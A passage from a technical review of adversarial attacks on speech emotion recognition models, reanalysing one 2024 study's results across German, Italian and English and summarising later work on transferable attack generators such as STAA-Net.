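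The large differences in FGSM's perturbation across the three languages come mostly from the choice of ε. Accuracy was lowest at ε = 1.25 in German, ε = 0.5 in Italian and ε = 0.25 in English, so the German figure in the accuracy table reflects an ε five times the English one. At ε = 0.25, FGSM reduced accuracy to 17.1% in German, 7.3% in Italian and 14.6% in English, so German looks the most robust of the three to this attack.

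A larger perturbation budget did not always make an attack more effective. In English, the classifier's accuracy under FGSM rose from 14.6% at ε = 0.25 to 20.7% at ε = 1. FGSM takes a single step, and a long step can go past the region where the gradient at the original clip accurately approximates the change in loss.

FGSM should also move every cell by exactly ε, yet at ε = 0.25 the mean perturbation was only 0.214, 0.218 and 0.198. Much of the gap comes from the network's design. With the layer sizes that Facchinetti and colleagues list, the convolution and pooling steps discard the last three of the 29 time steps in every slice and two of the 128 Mel bands. About 12% of the cells therefore have no effect on the label and a gradient of zero, which alone lowers the expected mean to 0.22.

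JSMA's average change is tiny because it altered very few cells. Each step changed a cell by 1, and the averages correspond to roughly 115 steps per clip in German, 70 in Italian and 80 in English. Even if every step changed a different cell, JSMA altered less than 0.4% of the 33,408 cells. Steps of 0.5 made the average change slightly smaller and left accuracy at 2.9% to 3.3%.

The tables show the L∞ version of C&W. The L2 version changed the cells far less, by 0.005 to 0.008 on average, and left more clips correctly classified (18.8% in German, 9.2% in Italian and 12.4% in English). Facchinetti and colleagues suspect that they initialised one of the versions badly. They did not run the L0 version because of a possible bug in the toolbox.

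DeepFool's figures are suspicious because its mean perturbation was larger than FGSM's in every language, whereas on images it needed much smaller changes than FGSM. Its mean perturbation was also 7 to 12 times BIM's and over 200 times that of the L2 version of C&W. Facchinetti and colleagues note that DeepFool was noisy but do not explain why.

The softmax at the end of the network may explain why DeepFool's changes were so large. DeepFool estimates the distance to a boundary by dividing the gap between two labels' scores by the rate at which the gap shrinks. If the gap before the softmax is 8 and shrinks by 1 per unit of distance, the boundary is 8 units away. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 99.97% and 0.03%. The gap between the probabilities is almost 1, but it shrinks by only 0.00067 per unit, because the softmax is nearly flat when one probability is close to 1.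 DeepFool would then estimate a distance of about 1,490 units, 186 times the true distance. Facchinetti and colleagues don't say whether DeepFool used the probabilities or the scores before the softmax, but this error would produce changes as large as the ones they found. DeepFool's perturbations are therefore poor evidence of how robust the three models are.

### The two black-box attacks

Facchinetti and colleagues let the few-pixel attack change one, five or ten cells.

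| Cells changed | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 66.9% | 64.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 56.6% | 43.3% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% |

Changing a single cell out of 33,408 lowered the English model's accuracy by 39 percentage points. The mean perturbations imply that the cell's value changed by about four standard deviations on average in English and about two and a half in German and Italian. The linear example from the first section can't explain this drop, because with weights of 0.001, a change of 4 in one cell would move the score by only 0.004. One reason for the drop may be the network's max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small block of cells, so a single spike can replace the other values in its block.

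The classifiers still labelled far more clips correctly after the few-pixel attack than after JSMA, but JSMA used the model's derivatives and could change as many cells as necessary. Facchinetti and colleagues recommend trying more than ten cells, because accuracy was still falling at ten in all three languages.

The boundary attack left fewer German clips correctly classified than every white-box attack except JSMA. Facchinetti and colleagues find it alarming that an attacker can do so well without knowing how the model works. But the boundary attack's changes to German clips were about five times as large as BIM's and 14 times as large as C&W's. It had at most 100 iterations to move each clip back towards the original, and it evidently stopped far from it. It also considered up to 30 candidates per iteration, so an attacker might have to query the model thousands of times for one clip,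 which a commercial service could notice or limit.

The boundary attack left 20.4% of English clips correctly classified, compared with 4.5% of German clips and 7.6% of Italian ones. Facchinetti and colleagues suggest that the attack may be sensitive to its initial settings, or that it may not suit spectrograms of English speech. The way the attack works points to the first explanation. Since it never accepts a step that restores the correct label, most of the surviving clips are probably ones for which it found no mislabelled starting point in its 100 tries. This could happen if the English model gave nearly every random input the same label, say "fear", because the attack would then rarely find a mislabelled starting point for a fearful clip. Each of the five English labels has a fifth of the original recordings, close to the share of clips that survived. This explanation doesn't depend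 on any feature of the English language. It is a guess, but breaking down the surviving clips by emotion would test it.

### What the altered clips sound like

The attacks changed values in the spectrogram, which must be converted back to audio to be heard. Facchinetti and colleagues report that listeners can usually detect an attacked clip because it is noticeably quieter, but they give no results from a formal listening test.

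Facchinetti and colleagues attribute the drop in volume to an almost uniform decrease in the spectrogram's values, with a few isolated points standing out. But all of their example images show clips attacked with JSMA, which changed fewer than one cell in 250, in the best settings by raising it, so it can't have lowered the whole spectrogram. The software may have scaled each image and sound to its highest value, so that a few raised cells made everything else look darker and sound quieter. In that case the drop in volume would come from the playback, and an attacker could avoid it by scaling the sound differently. Listeners might then notice the raised cells as clicks or tones, but Facchinetti and colleagues don't discuss this.

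### The conclusions about language

Facchinetti and colleagues infer "with confidence" that the three languages "demonstrate equivalent susceptibility" in speech emotion recognition, but they also conclude that English appears the most susceptible and Italian the most resistant. They suggest that gradient-based attacks may be independent of language, or at least less dependent on it than black-box attacks.

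The ranking of languages comes from a points system in which the language with the lowest accuracy under each attack gets 1 point and the one with the highest gets 3. English totals 12, only one point below German's 13, and Italian totals 17. The points also don't reflect the size of the differences, so JSMA's gap of less than one percentage point between German and Italian counts as much as the boundary attack's gap of 16 percentage points between German and English. A plain average of the seven accuracies gives 13.0% for German, 12.3% for English and 11.1% for Italian, which would make Italian the most susceptible. The explanation above for BIM, DeepFool and C&W further weakens the case for Italian resistance, since those are three of the four attacks in which Italian scored 3 points.

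Facchinetti and colleagues draw opposite conclusions from the large perturbations in German. In one passage they suggest that gradient-based attacks may be less effective on German, and in another they conclude that German is especially vulnerable to them. The first reading is the usual one, because a model that is fooled only by larger changes is harder to attack. The best evidence for it comes from C&W, which searches for a small change and left similar accuracies in all three languages. German clips needed about twice the change that English clips did (0.053 against 0.027), though the units may differ slightly if Facchinetti and colleagues standardised each corpus separately.

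These results don't properly test the suggestion that gradient-based attacks depend less on language. The suggestion rests on white-box accuracies differing by only a few points between languages, while the few-pixel results differ by 22 points and the boundary results by 16. But most of the white-box attacks were strong enough to defeat almost any clip, so they would give similar results even if one model were much more fragile than another. The few-pixel attack, limited to ten cells, was weak enough for differences between the models to show. The closest gradient-based equivalent is FGSM at ε = 0.25, and its results range from 7.3% in Italian to 17.1% in German. A better test would run BIM on all three models at the same budgets, well below 0.25, where it fails on a good share of the clips.

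## Whether the differences between languages and between speakers are real

The supplement to Facchinetti and colleagues' 2024 comparison gives the accuracy for every attack setting, split by the speaker's sex, and the number of test clips from men and women. Multiplying each accuracy by the number of clips gives the number classified correctly. These counts can be used to test the ranking of English as the most susceptible language and Italian as the most resistant, and they don't support most of it. Some differences between the three models are too large to be due to chance, but nothing in the experiment shows that language causes them.

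### The same budget for every language

The headline FGSM accuracies come from a different ε in each language, but the supplement has all five budgets.

| ε | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.1% | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 12.8% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.75 | 11.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 7.7% | 20.7% |
| 1.25 | 10.9% | 8.1% | 19.8% |

Italian, supposedly the most resistant language, has the lowest accuracy in every row. At ε = 0.25, its accuracy fell by 80 percentage points, compared with 76 for English and 74 for German. German looks more robust than English at the smallest ε but less robust at the other four, so their order depends on ε.

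English accuracy levels off at about 20% from ε = 0.75 upwards, close to the English result for the boundary attack. As suggested for that result, the English model may be giving the same label to all unrecognisable input. If so, its accuracy at large budgets has little to do with resistance to the attack.

### Clips that stay correct under strong attacks

Most of the clips that the model classified correctly under BIM, DeepFool and C&W may be ones it had misclassified before the attack. By default, the toolbox moves each clip away from the label the model predicted, so an attack on a misclassified clip can push it onto the right label. The toolbox's developers advise against supplying true labels in untargeted attacks, because a change computed from the true label can leak that label to the model. CleverHans, another attack library, has the same default.

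The results by sex allow a test, but the supplement evidently swaps the German figures for women and men under C&W, so these need correcting first. It gives accuracy as 0.076 for women and 0.065 for men. The German test set has 522 clips from women and 315 from men, and no whole number of clips out of 522 rounds to 0.076, since 39 gives 0.075 and 40 gives 0.077. If the figures are swapped, they match 34 correct clips from women and 24 from men. That makes 58 correct out of 837, which matches the overall accuracy of 0.069.

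The same mistake seems to affect C&W and the boundary attack in all three languages. For the boundary attack in English, the figure printed for men is 0.205. No whole number of the 895 men's clips gives that figure when rounded, but 184 of the 896 women's clips does. For the L2 version of C&W in Italian, the men's figure of 0.108 is likewise impossible with 488 clips but fits 54 of the 499 women's clips. The table below swaps the C&W columns back.

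| Speakers | Wrong before the attack | Correct after BIM | Correct after DeepFool | Correct after C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German women | 8.2% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| German men | 10.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Italian women | 14.8% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Italian men | 10.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| English women | 8.9% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| English men | 8.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 5.8% |

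In German and Italian, the sex with more errors before the attack has more correct clips after it, under all three attacks. In English, the two sexes started with the same error rate, and both average 5.7% correct over the three attacks. Facchinetti and colleagues noticed part of this pattern, that the sex with the better original accuracy often did worse under attack, and concluded that original accuracy is an unreliable guide to vulnerability. The pattern would be expected if most of the clips that are correct after an attack were misclassified before it.

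JSMA provides a separate check. It always aims at a particular label, so an untargeted run has to choose one. If it chooses at random among the four labels the model did not give, a quarter of the clips the model had mislabelled will end up with the right label, and accuracy under attack should be 2.3% in German, 3.2% in Italian and 2.2% in English. The actual figures, averaged over the four step sizes that Facchinetti and colleagues tried, were 2.5%, 2.8% and 2.2%. BIM, DeepFool and C&W would restore more right labels because they tend to push a clip towards the nearest alternative, and when a model is wrong, its second-ranked label is often right.

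Vanishing gradients are the main rival explanation. When a model is almost certain of the right label, the loss is so close to zero that the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. FGSM and BIM then have no direction in which to change the clip, so the model still classifies it correctly at every budget. BIM's results fit this pattern, with the same accuracy from ε = 0.25 to ε = 1.25.

The average size of the FGSM changes limits how many clips can have had a zero gradient, because those clips don't change and so lower the average. About 12% of the cells have no effect on the label in any clip, so the average at ε = 0.25 should be about 0.221 if every clip changed. The Italian average was 0.218, so at most about 1% of Italian clips can have been unchanged, yet 7.6% stayed correct under BIM, whose first step uses the same gradient. In German, the limit is about 3%, and 6.7% stayed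 correct. Vanishing gradients therefore can't account for all the clips that stayed correct in either language. In English, the limit is about 10%, so vanishing gradients could account for all of the 5.9% that stayed correct. But C&W uses the scores before the softmax, which don't flatten out in this way, and it left about as many English clips correct as BIM did.

The evidence favours the explanation that the differences come from mistakes the model was already making before the attacks, but this is still a hypothesis. The study's published code, *thesis adversarial ml audio*, includes a notebook that runs the attacks. Rerunning it with the true labels, or counting how many of the surviving clips the model had labelled correctly before the attacks, could settle the question.

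### What the attack success rates must have been

Facchinetti and colleagues don't report attack success rates, but their figures limit each rate to a range. The rate is lowest if every clip classified correctly after the attack was also classified correctly before it. It is highest if as many of those clips as possible were misclassified before the attack.

The Italian model, for example, labelled 861 of 987 clips correctly before the BIM attack and 75 after it. If all 75 were among the original 861, the attack succeeded on 786 of those 861, or 91%. If all 75 were among the 126 clips the model had originally mislabelled, the attack succeeded on all 861.

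| Attack | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 93–100% | 91–100% | 94–100% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | 81–91% | 92–100% | 84–94% |
| Few-pixel, ten cells | 40–50% | 58–73% | 65–74% |
| Boundary | 95–100% | 91–100% | 78–87% |

These ranges don't depend on which explanation of the surviving clips is right. The differences between languages vary by attack. Under BIM the ranges overlap almost completely, so they don't support ranking the languages. The few-pixel attack was clearly less successful on German than on the other two, and the boundary attack was clearly less successful on English. FGSM was more successful on Italian than on German, though only just.

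The points system of Facchinetti and colleagues hides this because three of its seven comparisons (BIM, DeepFool and C&W) follow the models' original error rates. Without those three, and with the common FGSM budget of 0.25, German, Italian and English have 8 points each.

### How much could be chance

Under BIM, 75 of 987 Italian clips (7.6%) and 105 of 1,791 English clips (5.9%) were still classified correctly. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent clips is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.84 percentage points for Italian and 0.56 for English. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.0 points. The difference is 1.7 points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 9% of the time.

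This calculation makes the standard error too small because the clips are not independent. The data include nine versions of each recording, some long enough to yield more than one clip, and a fifth of all these clips make up the test set. An Italian test clip therefore shares its recording with about two other test clips on average, and an English one with a little under two. If all the clips from one recording stay correct or fail together, the standard error of the difference rises to about 1.7 points, as large as the difference itself. The true standard error is probably between 1.0 and 1.7 points, because a copy raised by three semitones, for example, differs slightly from the original and may not always give the same result.

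DeepFool produced the largest gap of these three attacks, at 8.6% for Italian and 5.2% for English. The gap is about 3.2 standard errors if the clips are independent, which is hard to dismiss, but 1.9 if the copies are fully dependent. Even a solid difference would mean little if the surviving clips are ones the models had already misclassified before the attack, because the Italian model made more of those mistakes (12.8% against 8.9%). The three attacks also aren't three independent pieces of evidence, because many of the same clips probably survived each one.

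After the few-pixel attack altered ten cells, accuracy was 54.7% for German and 32.2% for English, a difference of 11 standard errors if the clips are independent and about 6 if they are fully dependent. The FGSM gap between German and Italian at ε = 0.25 is between 3.5 and 6.4 standard errors. New test clips from the same recordings would almost certainly show both gaps again.

### One corpus and one model per language

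These standard errors account only for the choice of test clips, so they measure how certain we can be that this German model resists the few-pixel attack better than this English model does. To attribute the difference to language, we would need to know how much the result varies across corpora and training runs within the same language. Facchinetti and colleagues attacked one model per language, trained on one corpus, so they have only one observation of each language.

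Accuracy can differ a good deal between training runs of the same design. In the trial of scaling methods, the preliminary network averaged 62% on English with standardised spectrograms. When Facchinetti and colleagues trained the same design on the same kind of input for their comparison of architectures, it averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of 11 points over three random splits. The final design was steadier, and its smaller early version varied by 3 points or less. These figures are for unaltered clips. The attacks were run on only one trained copy of each final model, so nobody knows how much accuracy under attack would vary between training runs.

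The final models also differed in training settings other than the learning rate. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training to discourage memorising, was 60% before the LSTM layer in English and 30% in German and Italian. The English model updated its weights after every 128 clips, the German one after every 32 and the Italian one after every 8. Tuning each model to its own corpus makes sense for accuracy, but any of these settings might also affect how much altering a few cells changes the output.

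The choice of labels is a more serious problem, and it was avoidable. The three final sets share only two labels, but before Facchinetti and colleagues removed any, the corpora had six in common: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral and sadness. Keeping those six would have left 454 German recordings, 504 Italian and 1,056 English, more than the study used in each language. Instead, they chose labels separately for each corpus, so the German model had to distinguish between boredom, neutral speech and sadness, while the English model had to distinguish between fear and surprise. How much an attack must change a clip to get it misclassified depends on how similar the other labels are, so different label sets could produce different accuracies under attack even within one language.

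The pipeline cuts long recordings into several clips and loops any short remainder, which affected the German recordings more than the English ones. Each version of an English recording produced about 1.04 clips on average, so nearly all of them fitted into one. Each version of a German recording produced 1.37, which means that more than a quarter of the German clips are second or later pieces. Many of these must be fragments repeated several times. A clip that repeats the same half-second might well be harder to attack by changing ten cells, because the cue survives in the other repetitions. That would help explain the result for the few-pixel attack without involving the German language. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by comparing repeated and unrepeated clips within the German corpus.

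The random split may also have put near-copies of the test clips in the training data. According to *thesis adversarial ml audio*, the altered copies are made during preprocessing, and the test sets are a fifth of the clips counted after that step. If the split assigned each clip at random, then for any test clip, at least eight other clips from the same recording each had a 64% chance of going into the training set. The chance that none did is below 1 in 3,000. Practically every test clip would then have near-copies in the training data, on average about seven in German and Italian and five in English. The attacks would have tested the models on recordings they had partly memorised, to a different degree in each language.

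### Men's and women's speech

Facchinetti and colleagues report that white-box attacks were more effective on men's speech in 9 of 15 comparisons (five attacks in each of three languages). If sex made no difference, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 would occur 61% of the time. With the C&W columns swapped back, the count becomes 10 of 15, and a split at least that uneven would still occur 30% of the time.

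Neither count is very informative, because nine of the comparisons involve BIM, DeepFool and C&W, where the result mostly follows the original errors. FGSM is a better guide. At ε = 0.25 it left 20.5% of women's clips and 11.4% of men's clips correct in German, 16.4% and 12.7% in English, and 8.4% and 6.1% in Italian. Men's accuracy was lower in 14 of the 15 combinations of language and budget. These combinations are not independent, because the five budgets reuse the same clips and the same model, so it would be misleading to treat them as 15 separate tests and put the probability of a split this uneven, in either direction, at about one in a thousand. Counting each model once, men's accuracy was lower in all three languages, and there is a 25% probability that all three would differ in the same direction by chance.

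The few-pixel attack shows much larger differences.

| Cells changed | German women | German men | Italian women | Italian men | English women | English men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 89.5% | 85.2% | 89.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 71.3% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 69.1% | 59.2% | 44.2% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 46.0% | 40.7% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| 10 | 60.3% | 45.4% | 33.9% | 38.9% | 41.9% | 22.5% |

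With ten cells altered, the English model labelled 41.9% of women's clips correctly but only 22.5% of men's, although it had been equally accurate on both before the attack. In German, the gap was 15 points in the same direction. In Italian, accuracy was higher for men, but only by 5 points, 4 of which were there before the attack. The attack clearly widened the Italian gap only when it altered a single cell, which brought the gap to 9 points.

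A general acoustic explanation, such as the lower pitch of men's voices, should hold in every language, so the Italian result counts against it. The German and English results still deserve a follow-up, because FGSM and the few-pixel attack work quite differently and both did more damage to men's speech in those two languages.

The gap between the sexes also complicates the comparison between languages. Under the few-pixel attack, English had the lowest accuracy among men, 16 points below Italian, but Italian had the lowest among women, 8 points below English. The English corpus has equal numbers of men and women, so its overall accuracy of 32.2% averages two very different results. The German test set is 62% women's speech, which raises its overall accuracy by about two points compared with an even mix.

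The attacks changed men's clips less than women's in 11 of Facchinetti and colleagues' 15 white-box comparisons, or in 13 if the C&W columns are swapped back here too. Most of these differences are tiny. For example, BIM changed English women's clips by 0.149 on average and men's by 0.146. FGSM's average doesn't measure how much change a clip needed, because the attacker sets ε in advance.

For the few-pixel attack, the average size of the change seems to reflect little more than the success rate. With one altered cell, the average change was 42% larger for English men than for English women, but the fall in accuracy was also 47% larger. Dividing the total change per clip by the fall in accuracy gives between 9.9 and 11.4 standard deviations for both sexes in all three languages. Presumably the software returns a clip unaltered when its search fails, so only successful attacks add to the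 average. If so, a successful one-cell attack needed a spike of about ten standard deviations in every group, and the overall averages of four in English and two and a half in German and Italian understate the spike because they include failures. A spike that large should be easy to detect or cut off, at least when the attacker alters only one cell.

Whether the gaps in the few-pixel results extend beyond these particular actors depends on how much individual actors differ. The clip counts make the gaps look more certain than they are, since the 896 English women's clips come from only 12 women. If each actor were treated as one observation, the English gap of 19 points would still be significant at the 5% level unless the standard deviation of accuracy under attack between actors was more than about 23 points. The German gap of 15 points, based on five men and five women, would be significant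 only if the standard deviation was below about 10 points. The Italian gap, based on three men and three women, would be significant only if it was below about 2 points, which is hardly plausible. Facchinetti and colleagues report no accuracies for individual actors, but breaking the existing results down by actor would give the standard deviation without running another attack.

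## Attack generators built to transfer, on Italian and English speech

The 2024 comparison left open whether an attack prepared on one emotion classifier also works on another. Zhao Ren, Björn Schuller and colleagues have studied this question since 2020. They began with ordinary gradient attacks on Italian speech, then trained attack generators meant to fool networks not used in the generators' training.

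Their main corpus is DEMoS (Database of Elicited Mood in Speech), which contains 9,365 emotional recordings of 23 Italian women and 45 Italian men. The researchers who recorded it induced the emotions instead of asking speakers to act them. The labels are anger, disgust, fear, guilt, happiness, sadness and surprise. The group left out neutral speech because there were only 332 neutral recordings. They kept the test speakers out of the training data, which the 2024 comparison did not do.

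### FGSM and adversarial training on DEMoS

In *Generating and protecting against adversarial attacks for deep speech-based emotion recognition models*, Ren, Baird and colleagues (2020) attacked three convolutional networks that take log-Mel spectrograms as input. The networks were CNN-4, which has four convolutional layers, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are deeper designs from image recognition. They measured performance by unweighted average recall (UAR), the share of each emotion's recordings that the network recognises, averaged over the emotions. Guessing among seven emotions gives a UAR of about 14%. Without an attack, the test UAR was 83.6% for both CNN-4 and VGG-16 and 81.3% for ResNet-50.

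The attack was FGSM, re-run on each network, with ε from 0.02 to 0.10. Ren and colleagues show the loss in performance only as a curve, which Facchinetti and colleagues summarise as a fall in UAR from 0.8 to 0.2, so the largest ε left the networks not far above guessing. These ε values can't safely be compared with those in the 2024 comparison, because the two studies may have scaled their spectrograms differently.

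Ren and colleagues tried two defences. "Vanilla" adversarial training minimises the average of the network's loss on a clean spectrogram and its loss on the FGSM version. Similarity-based training weights each of these losses by 0.4 and adds the distance between the network's final feature vectors for the two versions, weighted by 0.2. The distance term is meant to make the network represent both versions alike, since they carry the same emotion. The table gives the test UAR for the smallest and largest ε.

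| Network | ε | Vanilla, clean | Vanilla, attacked | Similarity, clean | Similarity, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-4 | 0.02 | 85.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| CNN-4 | 0.10 | 88.0% | 57.0% | 75.2% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 81.7% | 77.4% | 79.8% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.10 | 84.5% | 67.8% | 73.4% | 49.8% |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 84.7% | 80.6% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 87.0% | 71.6% | 83.3% | 76.9% |

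At ε = 0.10, training raised UAR on attacked recordings from roughly 20% to between 50% and 77%. Across the five values of ε, similarity-based training gave the higher UAR on attacked recordings in 11 of 15 comparisons, while vanilla training always gave the higher UAR on clean ones. Vanilla training also gave a higher clean UAR than ordinary training. VGG-16 reached 86.7% at ε = 0.08, compared with 83.3% from adding random noise to the training spectrograms.

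These results call for caution for two reasons. The defended networks were tested only against FGSM, the single-step attack they had trained on, and an iterated attack such as BIM might have done much more damage. Results also vary between training runs. With similarity-based training, VGG-16 scored 65.3% on clean test recordings at ε = 0.08 but 83.3% at ε = 0.10. A larger ε should not raise the score by 18 points, so the first run probably went badly.

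### One generator trained against several networks

Later in 2020, Ren, Han and colleagues replaced FGSM with a generator and attacked the same three networks (*Enhancing Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Lifelong Learning*). Its four convolutional layers have filters that sample the spectrogram at wider and wider spacing, so the change it makes to a cell depends on a patch of 61 by 61 cells, covering nearly all 64 Mel bands and about one second of speech. A sigmoid function keeps every output between 0 and 1, so the generator can add energy to a cell but not remove it.

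The generator's training loss is

0.02 × max(p(correct) − p(best other), 0) + 0.98 × mean squared change.

The first term of the loss falls to zero once the target network scores a wrong label above the correct one, and the second keeps the change small. Ren and colleagues call the attack black-box because the generator has no access to the target's parameters. But reducing this loss by gradient descent means passing gradients back through the target, so only the attacks on networks left out of training are black-box in the usual sense.

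A generator trained on one network and then fine-tuned on a second tends to forget how to fool the first. Training on both at once avoids this but needs more time and memory. Ren and colleagues instead used elastic weight consolidation, a form of lifelong learning, which adds a penalty to the loss for the second network:

λ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the generator's weights, θᵢ* is its value after training on the first network, and Fᵢ measures how much that weight mattered for fooling the first network. If one weight has an F of 1 and another has an F of 0.01, the penalty for changing the first is 100 times the penalty for changing the second by the same amount. The generator therefore adapts mainly by changing weights that mattered little before. The generator trained for 10,000 iterations on the first network and 1,000 on each later one.

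The table gives the test UAR of each target network, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. "New" marks a network that the generator had not trained against.

| Generator's training | CNN-4 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.6% | 83.6% | 81.3% |
| CNN-4 only | 21.9% | 46.1% (new) | 54.5% (new) |
| CNN-4 and VGG-16 together | 23.0% | 17.9% | 49.1% (new) |
| CNN-4, then VGG-16, fine-tuned | 48.6% | 16.1% | 54.7% (new) |
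| CNN-4, then VGG-16, lifelong | 30.1% | 29.7% | 46.9% (new) |
| ResNet-50 only | 56.0% (new) | 42.1% (new) | 20.7% |
| ResNet-50 and VGG-16 together | 52.6% (new) | 19.8% | 22.9% |
| ResNet-50, then VGG-16, fine-tuned | 53.0% (new) | 18.1% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-50, then VGG-16, lifelong | 54.1% (new) | 21.7% | 36.3% |

The attacks transferred between networks. A generator trained on a single network cut the UAR of the others by 27 to 42 points, compared with roughly 60 points for its own target. Lifelong learning mostly helped the generator stay effective against networks it had already been trained on. After further training on VGG-16, it reduced CNN-4's UAR to 30.1% with the lifelong-learning penalty and 48.6% without it. Lifelong learning helped less against unseen networks, lowering UAR by about 8 points for ResNet-50 and about 2 for CNN-4 compared with training on a single network.

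Even these gains may be slightly overstated. Ren and colleagues chose λ on the development set and apparently looked for a value that worked on all three networks, including the one left out of training, so that network wasn't entirely unseen. They also don't report perturbation sizes. The loss discourages large changes but doesn't cap them, so one generator may beat another simply by making larger changes.

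The paper concludes that a generator trained against a shallow target such as CNN-4 transfers better than one trained against a deep target. This holds on the development set, where the CNN-4 generator lowered ResNet-50's score by 33 points and the ResNet-50 generator lowered CNN-4's by only 14. On the test set, the two drops were 27 and 28 points, so I wouldn't rely on the target's depth to predict transfer.

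### How STAA-Net decides what to change

*STAA-Net*, by Yi Chang, Zhao Ren and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* in 2025. Its system, also called STAA-Net, alters the waveform instead of the spectrogram and tries to change only a small share of the values.

Its generator is an adjusted Wave-U-Net, a network that researchers first built to separate sound sources. One block compresses the recording in time, and two others expand it again to full length. The first expanding block produces a magnitude vᵢ for each value of the waveform, which a clip operation limits to between −ε and ε. The second produces a score qᵢ, which a threshold of 0.5 turns into a switch mᵢ that is either 0 or 1. The perturbation is the product of the two:

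δᵢ = vᵢ × mᵢ

A threshold has no useful gradient, because a slight change in the score almost never flips the switch. During training, the generator therefore applies the threshold only half the time, at random, and otherwise uses the raw score in place of the switch. (The printed rule turns the switch on when the score is below 0.5. That is presumably a misprint, since the loss below pulls scores towards their switches.)

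The loss has four terms:

L = L_adv + 0.001 ‖v‖₂ + 0.0001 ‖m‖₁ + 0.0001 ‖q − m‖₂

- L_adv is the surrogate's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. It stops falling once the wrong label leads by a set margin.
- ‖v‖₂ keeps the magnitudes small.
- ‖m‖₁ counts the switches that are on, so reducing it makes the perturbation sparser.
- ‖q − m‖₂ pulls each score towards 0 or 1, so that the generator behaves similarly with and without the threshold.

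Chang and colleagues argue that such a generator should overfit the surrogate less than an iterated gradient attack such as PGD does. PGD optimises each perturbation for one recording against one network, so it can exploit quirks in how that network responds to that recording. A generator uses the same weights for thousands of recordings, so it has to find patterns that work repeatedly, and these are more likely to work on another network trained on the same speech. However, a pattern may work on every recording and still be peculiar to the surrogate, and the 2020 generators did far more damage to their own targets than to new ones.

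### Success rates on DEMoS and IEMOCAP

Chang and colleagues attacked four classifiers. Emo18 and Zhao19 are small networks of about a million parameters that combine convolutional and LSTM layers and were trained from scratch. Wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM have about 90 million parameters each and were pretrained on a large collection of English speech before training on emotions. Emo18 and wav2vec 2.0 served as surrogates, one at a time.

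The English corpus was IEMOCAP, with four labels (anger, happiness, neutral and sadness). The budget was ε = 0.05 on DEMoS and 0.01 on IEMOCAP. In the table, † marks a direct attack on the surrogate, and all other success rates are for transferred attacks. All figures are for the test sets.

| Corpus | Surrogate | Attack | Values changed | Signal-to-noise ratio | Emo18 | Zhao19 | Wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
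|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMoS | Emo18 | PGD | 9.9% | 17.4 dB | 67.8%† | 52.7% | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| DEMoS | Emo18 | SparseFool | 98.0% | 17.5 dB | 13.4%† | 12.7% | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| DEMoS | Emo18 | STAA-Net | 6.3% | 17.5 dB | 78.5%† | 53.6% | 41.3% | 28.4% |
| DEMoS | Wav2vec 2.0 | PGD | 23.1% | 17.5 dB | 74.2% | 65.1% | 99.1%† | 33.6% |
| DEMoS | Wav2vec 2.0 | SparseFool | 99.7% | 17.3 dB | 39.3% | 43.2% | 48.5%† | 37.0% |
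| DEMoS | Wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 12.9% | 17.2 dB | 78.1% | 82.4% | 76.1%† | 52.1% |
| IEMOCAP | Emo18 | PGD | 29.2% | 17.0 dB | 80.3%† | 61.3% | 41.1% | 40.4% |
| IEMOCAP | Emo18 | SparseFool | 97.3% | 10.8 dB | 25.0%† | 19.6% | 11.0% | 15.4% |
| IEMOCAP | Emo18 | STAA-Net | 25.0% | 16.0 dB | 71.2%† | 79.2% | 46.4% | 51.2% |
| IEMOCAP | Wav2vec 2.0 | PGD | 15.9% | 19.9 dB | 54.4% | 47.5% | 91.8%† | 35.7% |
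| IEMOCAP | Wav2vec 2.0 | SparseFool | 96.3% | 19.9 dB | 26.6% | 23.5% | 30.7%† | 24.4% |
| IEMOCAP | Wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 4.6% | 19.8 dB | 61.9% | 54.6% | 65.3%† | 45.6% |

PGD here is a sparse version that changes a preset number of values at each step. SparseFool, which is related to DeepFool and meant to alter few values, altered nearly all of them. A fourth attack, which changed a single value of the waveform, almost never succeeded.

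The results fit the overfitting argument. PGD was more successful than STAA-Net in three of the four direct attacks, but STAA-Net was more successful in all 12 transferred attacks, by 11 points on average. On DEMoS, with wav2vec 2.0 as the surrogate, PGD changed 99% of the surrogate's labels and 34% of WavLM's, while STAA-Net changed 76% and 52%. On the validation sets, STAA-Net was more successful in 10 of the 12 transferred attacks. However, PGD was a fairly weak baseline, since it ran for at most 20 steps and used none of the modifications that other researchers have proposed to improve its transfer.

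STAA-Net is also fast once trained, taking 0.01 seconds per recording. PGD took about half a second to two seconds, and SparseFool took up to seven minutes.

### What counts as a success, and how audible it is

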